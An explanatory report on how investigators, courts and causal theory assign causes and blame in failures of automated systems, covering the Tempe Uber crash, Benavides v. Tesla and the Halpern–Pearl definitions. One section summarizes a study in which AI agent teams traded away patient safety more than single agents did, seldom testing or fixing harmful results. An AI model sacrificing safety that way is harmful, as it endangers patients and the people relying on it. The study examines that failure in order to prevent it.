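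The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, finding that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. The investigation could have ended there, but the Board also asked why she had stopped watching. It considered her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had not adequately recognized that risk or developed effective countermeasures. The Board therefore listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

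"Safety culture" here refers to specific decisions, not vaguely to whatever went wrong. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut safety drivers to one per car less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Each decision removed or omitted a safeguard while the company was testing software it expected to make mistakes.

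The NTSB made six recommendations, none of which concerned the operator personally. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing self-driving cars and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to have experts review applications before allowing tests, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to promote similar requirements in other states.

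### Systems approaches, and where to stop

Safety researchers have developed methods for tracing accidents back in this way. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann designed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for US military aviation. It sorts the human factors in an accident into four levels, from the act itself up to the organization. The table applies those levels to both cases.

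| HFACS level | Tempe, from the NTSB's findings | Austin, still to be established |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator looked at her phone | The agent answered "No" |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Automation complacency | The wording of the question; the agent's view of the bus |
| Unsafe supervision | Ineffective oversight of operators | Training and checking of remote agents |
| Organizational influences | Poor risk assessment and safety culture | Decisions about releases and driving near schools |

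The levels make it harder for an investigator to stop at the first row by accident. But they fit autonomous systems imperfectly because they classify human failings. The software's reliance on the agent's answer doesn't clearly fit in any row, unless it is treated as the result of someone's design decision.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) treats safety as a control problem, which accommodates software more easily. In its model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), people, software and organizations are all controllers. Each acts on the process below it, receives feedback, and relies on a model of that process that may be wrong. Accidents happen when the controls as a whole fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

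CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the model to a past accident. The analyst maps who controlled what, then works out each controller's responsibilities, what information it had and why its action seemed right at the time. The analyst also looks for flaws in how the controllers communicated and coordinated. In Austin, the software relied on the agent's judgment of the bus, while the agent relied on the car's cameras and the software's question. Each may have served as the other's safeguard without either having a clear view. A CAST analyst would also ask whether anyone later told the agent that the answer was wrong.

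Advocates of these methods dislike the idea of a single root cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns of "root cause seduction", in which investigators fix an operator error or technical fault but not the process behind it, and the same accident happens again. Ecosyste.ms' summary of the method, *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, also rejects the assumption that accidents come from "a few 'probable causes'". The NTSB must give its conclusions in that form. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the Tempe report, because the Board used its contributing factors and recommendations to cover what the probable cause left out.

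A more serious objection is that the chain of causes has no natural end. Waymo kept operating near schools partly because Texas allowed it to, Texas allowed it because of earlier choices by its legislature, and those choices had causes of their own. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, holds that accidents result from multiple factors, each necessary but sufficient only together. If so, removing any of them would have prevented the accident, and an investigator cannot decide where to stop by asking which ones were necessary. The evidence also usually gets weaker further back, and responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody is held accountable.

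The usual answer is that the purpose of the inquiry determines how far back it must go. A safety board can stop once it has traced the causes to the people who could prevent a recurrence. NHTSA has to go back as far as the defect and assess whether the fix is adequate, and a court can focus on the conduct of the parties before it. *Beyond "root cause"* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Human Reliability, makes a related practical argument about a 2016 chemical release in Atchison, Kansas, which affected 11,000 people after someone connected a road tanker to the wrong point. It argues that investigators need not reach the deepest causes every time, but that the deeper they go, the more options they have and the longer a fix lasts.

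I think the reply is mostly right, but purpose alone does not settle how far back an explanation must go, since two boards with the same mandate could still stop at different points.

 

A sensible working rule is to keep going back as long as the evidence supports the claim that a change at that point would have affected the event, and some identifiable person or body could have made that change. By that rule, Waymo's refusal to keep its cars off the road during school hours belongs in the explanation of the Austin incident, but the history of the Texas legislature probably does not.

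Deeper fixes may last longer, but only if somebody carries them out. After the Tempe crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available again during automated driving. But according to Koopman, the NTSB rated the responses to both of its Tempe recommendations to NHTSA unacceptable.

### When the organization is made of agents

Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams, where one agent divides up a job and others do the parts, so the organization behind a failure may consist partly of software. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether and why such teams act less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

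Their basic team had one project manager and eight coders. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other. The researchers ran the experiments on five of Anthropic's Claude models, about 30 times for each combination of model and setup.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. In a second task, they built a news recommender that had to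 balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. On the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on another task.

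The table shows how much safer each alternative was than the basic team, pooled across the five models. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Setup | Sepsis gain (points) | Recommender gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
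| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and had authority to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Only the combination worked fairly reliably on both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did making every coder responsible for safety. In a further set of ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead helped on Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

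Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, saw harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did these things less often. When they controlled for all three behaviors, the 24.1-point sepsis gap shrank to 3.9 points, a reduction of 84%. On the recommender the reduction was only 16% and not statistically significant, so diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis gap much better than the recommender gap.

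The researchers assigned the setups at random, so the setups did cause the differences in safety. The 84% is not a causal estimate, however, because nobody assigned the behaviors. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, which could introduce hindsight bias. To limit this, the researchers required it to quote the transcript directly for every behavior it recorded.

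The result describes a general tendency, which does not establish what went wrong in a single incident. An investigator would have to show from the trace that no agent tested the whole program, or that one saw the harm and did not act on it. Even then, there may be no faulty step. A coder that kept to its assigned part was following instructions, so the explanation has to go back to whoever designed the team and assigned no agent to check the whole program.

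## What has to be proved in court?

The NTSB made findings about a driver, a company and a state in the Tempe crash, but it did not settle who should pay. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a civil court decides that question when partial automation is involved.

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the victims' side. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate also sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a jury found the company 33% responsible.

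### Defect, cause and fault

In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the harm. In a strict product liability case, the claimant has to prove a defect instead of carelessness. Under Florida law, the claimant must show that the manufacturer's product was defective or unreasonably dangerous and that this proximately caused an injury, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

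Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another way the manufacturer could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Claimants can prove a defect under the first test alone, without proposing a better design. In practice they still need one to prove causation, because they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the defect.

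Causation has two parts. A factual cause is usually a but-for cause, one without which the harm would not have happened. Florida courts also ask whether the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the defendant wins. Some courts use the substantial-factor wording in place of the but-for test when either of two causes would have been enough alone. This problem has also led to formal definitions of cause.

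Proximate cause limits liability to factual causes that are close or foreseeable enough. Selling McGee the car may have been a but-for cause of the crash, but a court would not normally hold the salesperson liable for making the sale. Someone else's carelessness does not automatically release a manufacturer from liability, because a manufacturer may have to guard against carelessness it could foresee. An injury can have several proximate causes, and a defendant's conduct need not be the main one. Judges often discuss both factual cause and proximate cause under the name "proximate cause", which can hide that they are separate questions.

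The retailer with the deleted database would face the same questions. It might argue that the vendor should have required a person to confirm the deletion. But a confirmation step would have saved the data only if the employee who saw the request had refused it, so the argument depends on what that employee would have done.

Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility in percentages among everyone at fault. Tesla has to pay only its own share of the victims' losses, although some other states let a claimant collect the whole sum from one of several wrongdoers. The jury sets the percentages by judgment, not by a formula. A finding of 33% fault doesn't mean there was a 33% chance that Tesla caused the crash, because the jury first had to find causation more likely than not.

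### Was the driver the only cause?

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause, and the evidence against him was strong. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, and he overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed him a message that the cruise control would not brake. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and was looking down. He later agreed that a driver watching the road could have seen the intersection clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph.

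The claimants' own experts made concessions too. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, accepted that even without Autopilot, McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed. Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, said it would be "speculative" to claim that he would not have been using his phone in that case.

Tesla asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial. A judge can grant it only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, and the judge must draw reasonable inferences in that side's favor. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom denied it on the claims of defective design and failure to warn.

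Bloom reasoned that McGee's admission of fault did not make him the only person at fault. He had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. The claimants had evidence that the design made drivers complacent, and that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads where it knew the system was unlikely to work well. The experts said McGee would probably have been paying more attention with a safer design. Bloom acknowledged that no design could guarantee that he would have left his phone alone, but the claimants did not have to prove with certainty that he would have.

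The car's logs linked the argument about complacency to McGee's own driving. Autopilot checked whether a driver was attentive by sensing force on the steering wheel. After repeated warnings, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He could cancel one by pulling over and shifting into Park and then back into Drive, and on average he had Autopilot running again in 2.5 minutes. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

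The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled Autopilot's speed control and automatic emergency braking, though they agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree. Bloom left the dispute to the jury.

The claim of inadequate warnings also raised a problem of causation, because McGee had never read the owner's manual, which said that Autopilot's steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads. In Florida, a flaw in a warning that nobody read normally cannot be a proximate cause. There is an exception if the warning went unread because of the manufacturer, and Cummings said the manual, which drivers had to open on the car's touchscreen, was hard to get to. Bloom thought a jury should decide.

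She dismissed two other claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The claimants had proposed that mistakes in developing AI software might count as a manufacturing defect, but she saw no reason to relax the burden of proof just because the technology was new. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

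### Which experts could the jury hear?

A claimant in Florida has to prove a design defect through expert testimony, so the case depended on whether Moore and Cummings could testify. Federal judges decide this under the *Daubert* test, which comes from a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The party calling an expert must show that the expert is qualified, the method is reliable and the testimony will help the jury. The judge leaves weak but admissible opinions to cross-examination and does not decide whether the expert is right.

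The table gives Bloom's main rulings, including those on Ryan Harrington, an expert for Tesla.

| Evidence | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moore: a one-week ban after a strikeout would have prevented the crash | Admitted | McGee's logs and Moore's experience supported it |
| Moore and Cummings: Autopilot should not have worked on this road | Admitted | Tesla's own manual excluded such roads, and Tesla could have blocked them |
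| Cummings: force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention | Admitted | She relied on federal investigations and industry practice |
| Moore and Cummings: the car detected obstacles but did not warn or brake | Admitted | Vehicle data supported it |
| Moore: Tesla trained drivers too little | Excluded | He did not say what training was missing or how it would have helped |
| Cummings: Tesla warned and trained drivers too little | Admitted | She tied it to McGee's testimony and Tesla's practices |
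| Moore: releasing "beta" software was a significant risk | Excluded | He never explained what "beta" meant or why it was more dangerous |
| Harrington: daytime tests at 25 mph | Excluded | Conditions were too different from the crash |
| Harrington: night tests at about 60 mph | Admitted | Conditions were similar enough |

Moore's two rejected opinions may well be true, but he did not explain how he got from the evidence to the conclusion. Lawyers call this *ipse dixit*, an assertion that rests only on the expert's word.

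Moore's opinion about the one-week ban was slightly better supported. He reasoned that if the strikeout earlier in the trip had triggered a ban, Autopilot would have been off at the intersection. Tesla replied that a different rule would have changed when McGee got his strikeouts, and Bloom called this persuasive. Moore also argued that McGee liked Autopilot so much that he would have driven more carefully to avoid losing it for a week. He based this partly on an "empirical study" that consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed that it was hardly a study, but accepted it as professional experience. She added that Tesla had since introduced a similar ban, and presumably expected some benefit from it.

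Cummings used NTSB findings about other Tesla crashes. The law bars an NTSB report from damages suits over a matter the report mentions, which may be why the order does not cite the law as an obstacle.

Harrington tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to try to show that no 2019 car could have avoided the crash. In the last phase he rebuilt much of the scene, with a black 2010 Tahoe behind road signs, a stop sign and a flashing red light, and had a robot drive toward it at McGee's speed. When a party recreates an accident, the conditions have to be substantially similar to the original. The claimants objected that the cars' driver-assistance features were off. Tesla replied that this was accurate because McGee had overridden Autopilot. Since the two sides disputed what had been switched on, Bloom could not say which version of the test would be faithful to the crash, and she let the jury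 see it. The tests could show that other cars on sale would not have stopped, but they had little bearing on whether a driver without Autopilot would have looked up.

### The missing crash file

For years, the claimants lacked the most detailed record of the crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how they eventually got it. After a serious crash, the computer that runs Autopilot packs its data into a single file called a collision snapshot. McGee's car uploaded one to Tesla's servers, within about three minutes according to Electrek (2025), and a server confirmed that it had arrived. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion, as was standard for Teslas. Unlinking a file generally leaves its contents in place until the computer overwrites them.

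About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the Autopilot computer and the car's media unit to a Tesla service center. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Moore explained that powering on the computer was risky because doing so could start automatic processes, such as software updates, on the chip that held the snapshot.

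Tesla told the claimants that it did not have the file. In 2024 the claimants got the two units back from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer to see what was there, but a hacker advising the claimants, known online as greentheonly, strongly opposed this. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to extract the data. In October he searched a forensic copy, which reproduces a chip's contents so that nobody has to work on the original. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

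Tesla later said in court that the file had been on its servers all along. Testimony from its Autopilot team suggested that someone at the company had probably deleted a copy from the central database, which is consistent with Tesla's statement only if another copy remained on its servers.

The hacker turned the data into an augmented video, which overlays the software's detections on the camera footage. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also shows the software planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

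Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla's initial failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered the company to reimburse the claimants for retrieving the data themselves. The claimants' lawyers still maintain that Tesla hid the file, while Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy". In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the jury should never have heard about the dispute, because Bloom had rejected the accusation of bad faith and found that the claimants had suffered no prejudice. Evidence about the dispute may have hurt Tesla a great deal, but without the forensic copy, the jury might never have seen the video, which both sides relied on.

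### The verdict and the appeal

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put Angulo's losses at $70 million, making Tesla's share $23.1 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share for Benavides Leon's estate as $19.5 million, which implies total losses of about $59 million. Tesla therefore owes about $42.6 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

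Punitive damages require proof of more than a defect. The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that the jury had to find intentional misconduct or gross negligence by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than "more likely than not". The claimants argued that Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot, and had ignored an NTSB recommendation to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

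Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending.

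In its post-trial motion, Tesla argues that the car met or exceeded industry standards, and that only one 2019 model, the Cadillac CT6, restricted its driver assistance to approved roads. Tesla considers the comparison unfair because the CT6 let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The company also argues that almost any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that making manufacturers pay for this will discourage them from adding such features. The Chamber similarly objects to a duty to install features not standard in the industry.

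The claimants answered in the trial court that they had never demanded a perfect car, only "a far less deadly one". They argue that Tesla should have expected McGee's carelessness, because its system encouraged drivers to rely on it and did little to keep them attentive. Bloom noted that following industry standards is evidence that a design is sound, but does not prove it.

Tesla's best argument on causation seems to be its challenge to the experts. Bloom repeatedly treated gaps in their reasoning as matters for the jury to weigh. Tesla cites the official notes to a 2023 change in the evidence rules, which warn judges not to excuse an unreliable method this way. If the appeals court agrees and excludes the opinions on causation, the claimants may have too little evidence left to support the verdict.

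The punitive award is also disputed. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That finding does not settle the issue, since a company can be grossly negligent even if someone else was more to blame. A more serious difficulty for the claimants is *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom distinguished it because the claimants in her case had more evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed. Tesla also says that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla itself owes, which would reduce the $200 million award to about $128 million.

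### What the crash file could not settle

The video established that the car's computer had detected the Tahoe, but at 62 mph the car would cover the remaining 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. Under the braking assumptions the NTSB used for San Antonio, a car needs about 147 feet to stop from that speed, so automatic braking could just have prevented the collision if it had begun almost as soon as the computer detected the Tahoe. A warning would have helped much less, because if McGee had taken 1.5 seconds to respond, he would still have hit the Tahoe at more than 50 mph.

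An earlier detection gives the claimants a better argument. Cummings found that the software detected the stop sign from about 200 feet away. In Harrington's reconstruction, the sign stood roughly 138 feet before the Tahoe, so the car was then about 338 feet, or 3.7 seconds, from the Tahoe. A driver who responded within two seconds could have stopped in time, although someone reaching for the floor might well take longer. McGee also knew that Autopilot did not stop for signs.

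The file also does not settle what "detected" means. Tesla says the detections came from "shadow mode", software that gathered data for future features and could neither brake nor steer. If so, the video shows what the computer had registered, but not what the braking system could act on. The detections still suggest that the hardware could do more than Tesla used it for. They do not show how often the software would have reacted to obstacles that weren't there, which was Tesla's reason for not letting it brake.

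Smith told the jury that the video proved McGee had time to react. McGee's own testimony about a clear view of 1,000 feet is much better evidence of that.

None of this data could show how McGee would have behaved in a differently designed car. Strikeouts happen only while Autopilot is in use, so his 23 strikeouts offer no comparison with his driving when it was off. The system detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, while he was looking for his phone, so the longer ban Moore proposed might only have taught him to hold the wheel more reliably without watching the road.

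Cummings's proposal to monitor drivers with a camera addresses that problem more directly. But Ford's cameras classified both drivers in the 2024 BlueCruise crashes as attentive, so the outcome would have depended on how well Tesla's cameras worked and how quickly they gave a warning. If Tesla's records show that drivers became more attentive after the company introduced such a ban, they would support Moore's claim about drivers in general much better than his conversations did, but they still would not prove what McGee would have done.

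## When several things went wrong, which of them was a cause?

In *Benavides*, the experts argued about whether a different Autopilot would have prevented the crash. In some incidents, everyone can agree that no single change would have prevented the harm, because something else would still have caused it. Under the but-for test, none of the several things that went wrong then counts as a cause.

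### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose a driverless car's sensor misses a stalled truck, and a technician who disabled the car's brakes the night before forgot to reconnect them. Fixing either fault alone would not have prevented the crash, because the car needed both a working sensor and working brakes to stop. Neither fault is therefore a but-for cause of the crash, a problem known as overdetermination. Under the but-for test, the sensor's maker and the technician's employer can each point to the other fault and avoid responsibility.

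Suppose that an AI agent mistakenly deletes a file at 2:00. A scheduled cleanup job, which the file's owner had forgotten about, would have deleted it at 2:01. The agent's action isn't a but-for cause either, because the file would have been deleted anyway. But most people would still call it the cause, since the agent deleted the file and the job had nothing left to delete. This is preemption, in which one potential cause acts before another can. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives the legal scholar Richard Wright's example of two fires advancing on a house. If fire A burns the house down, most people would call it the cause, even if fire B was certain to arrive later.

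Describing the harm more precisely doesn't solve the problem. The loss of the file at exactly 2:00 does depend on the agent, but it also depends on anything else that affected the timing, such as a slow network connection. And the owner is complaining about losing the file, not about losing it a minute early. Precision doesn't help with the car either, because it hits the truck at the same moment and speed whichever fault someone repairs.

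### Wright's NESS test

Wright's answer is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the idea, and Wright worked it out in detail. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that together were sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it.

This works well for the car. The facts that the car was heading for the truck and that the sensor missed the truck are together enough for a crash. The first alone is not enough, so the sensor's failure is a cause. The same argument applies to the brakes.

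The loss of the file is a harder case. "The job was due at 2:01" and "the server was running" together seem sufficient for the file to be gone by 2:02, and the second condition alone is not. By this reasoning the job was a cause of the loss, although it deleted nothing. Wright considered a similar case, in which a woman drinks poisoned tea and someone shoots her dead before the poison works. He held that the poison could be a cause only if she was alive when it took effect. Similarly, the job could be a cause only if the file still existed at 2:01, but the file was already gone by then.

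In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) objects that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, since the woman dies either way. He also asks where the additions would stop, since some people might be immune to the poison, or someone might have given her an antidote. He thinks the test needs a formal definition of "sufficient", which requires a model of how the events affect each other.

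*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) has since formalized the test in a language that tracks events and their effects over time, and turned it into a program. In its main example, two factories run by automated agents release wastewater, and either release alone would leave a village without drinking water. If one factory releases its wastewater hours earlier, it preempts the other, but if both release at once, both are causes. The method assumes that time moves in steps and that the outcome of every event is certain, but it suggests that Halpern's objection applies more to Wright's wording than to his idea.

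### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl start from a model instead. It has variables for the events that matter and structural equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Background conditions are "exogenous" variables, whose values are set outside the model. Only the remaining, "endogenous" variables can be causes.

An equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, the analyst performs an intervention, which means setting the variable to a new value, ignoring its usual equation and recalculating everything that depends on it.

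For the car, let S = 1 if the sensor misses the truck, B = 1 if the brakes are disabled, and C = 1 if there is a crash. Each variable is otherwise 0. Either fault is enough, so:

C = max(S, B)

In the 2005 form of the definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- **AC1.** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2(a).** There is some setting of other variables, called a contingency, under which changing the event would have removed the outcome.
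- **AC2(b).** If the event stays as it was, the outcome still happens under that contingency, or any part of it. This must hold even if the analyst returns any of the variables outside the contingency to their actual values.
- **AC3.** The cause contains nothing superfluous. "The sensor failed and the technician sneezed" is not a cause if the sensor's failure is enough.

AC2(a) is the but-for test, except that it also allows other things to be changed. AC2(b) limits those changes, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause in a sufficiently different world.

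To test the sensor, take the contingency in which the brakes work.

| Situation | S | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AC2(a): sensor works, brakes work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AC2(b): sensor misses the truck, brakes work | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the brakes work, the crash depends on the sensor, so the sensor's failure is a cause. The two faults have the same role in the equation, so the disabled brakes are also a cause.

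A similar model of the file gives the wrong answer. Let A = 1 if the agent issues its command, J = 1 if the job runs and L = 1 if the file is lost. Then L = max(A, J), which makes the job as much a cause as the agent, because the equation doesn't show which of them removed the file. Two more variables add this information, with AR = 1 if the agent removes the file and JR = 1 if the job does.

AR = A  
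JR = 1 if J = 1 and AR = 0; otherwise 0  
L = max(AR, JR)

In the actual case, A, J, AR and L are 1, and JR is 0. To test whether the agent's command was a cause, we suppose the job never runs. The file then survives if the agent does nothing and is lost if the agent issues its command, so the command is a cause.

To test whether the job was a cause, suppose the agent does nothing. The file then survives without the job, which satisfies AC2(a). With the job the file is lost, but AC2(b) requires that it still be lost when JR is set back to its actual value, 0. It survives, because neither the agent nor the job removes it. The job therefore fails AC2(b), and no other contingency lets it meet both conditions.

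Halpern concludes that anyone arguing about preemption needs a fact that depends on which candidate was the real cause. In a shooting, it might be which side the bullet entered from. For the file, it might be a line in the job's log recording that the job found nothing to delete. Without such a record, the definition cannot establish which candidate was the cause.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

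Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, switching one vote would not change the winner. Five other voters would have to switch first, making the result 6–5, before one more switch could. Each winning vote's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the result is 6–5, switching any one of the winner's six votes would change the winner, so each has a degree of 1.

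| Event | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A vote for the winner, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| A vote for the winner, 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| The sensor's failure, or the disabled brakes | 1 | 1/2 |
| The failure of one of two brake systems, if either could have stopped the car | 0 | 1 |
| The cleanup job | Not a cause | 0 |

The agent's degree is 1 if the analyst may consider a world in which the job runs but leaves the file in place. If that world seems too far-fetched, the analyst has to cancel the job instead. That is one change, so the degree is 1/2.

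These numbers are not shares of a whole, since the eleven votes add up to 11/6 and the six votes to 6. A jury's percentages, such as the 67% and 33% in *Benavides*, must add up to 100. If the crash would not have happened without McGee's inattention, and would not have happened without a defect in Autopilot, then the inattention and the defect each have a degree of 1, and the jury cannot use those degrees to divide the damages.

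The measure also gives a low degree to each fault in a badly built car. If ten faults would each have caused the crash alone, each has a degree of only 1/10, although the other nine don't make it any less serious. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive" and considers alternatives, such as giving some variables more weight or using 1/2^k so that the degree falls faster, but none of these makes it a measure of fault.

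Responsibility in this sense also does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a party should expect its action to have, averaged over the situations it considers possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

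For the technician, suppose there was a 1% chance that the car would meet a stopped vehicle, and a 10% chance that the sensor would miss it. If the sensor works, the disabled brakes have a degree of 1. If it doesn't, they have a degree of 1/2. The technician's degree of blame before the drive is:

0.01 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 0.0095

After the crash, when everyone knows what happened, the same calculation gives 1/2. The earlier figure is tiny because the hazard was rare, so it is a poor measure of how reckless it was to disable the brakes.

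The degree of blame also depends on whose beliefs the analyst uses. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies after taking a drug that the doctor didn't know was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by the doctor's own beliefs, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have known, since the danger was well documented, and by that standard the degree is high. For an agent's vendor, the comparable evidence might be an internal test in which the agent deleted live data. The definition lets the court choose the standard. It deliberately leaves out intentions and the other options a party had, so "blame" here is much narrower than legal fault.

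### Why norms matter

A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, and the Halpern–Pearl conditions can count both as causes, but most people would name only the match. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) explains this by what people consider normal. Oxygen is almost always present, so a world without it seems more far-fetched than one in which nobody struck a match. If the fire started in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, people might well name the oxygen.

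Whether people judge something to be a cause depends on rules as well as frequency. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only the assistant was allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both of them. In a version where both were allowed to take pens, the ratings were closer together.

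Norms also distinguish cases that have the same equations. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which is the same pattern as the car's two faults. The original definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, which seems wrong.

Halpern and Hitchcock address this by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. A world can be used to show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Showing that the antidote mattered requires a world where the coffee was poisoned, which is less normal than what happened, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause. When several events qualify as causes, the best cause is the one whose supporting world is the most normal. "Normal" can mean common, morally right, permitted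 by the rules or in proper working order.

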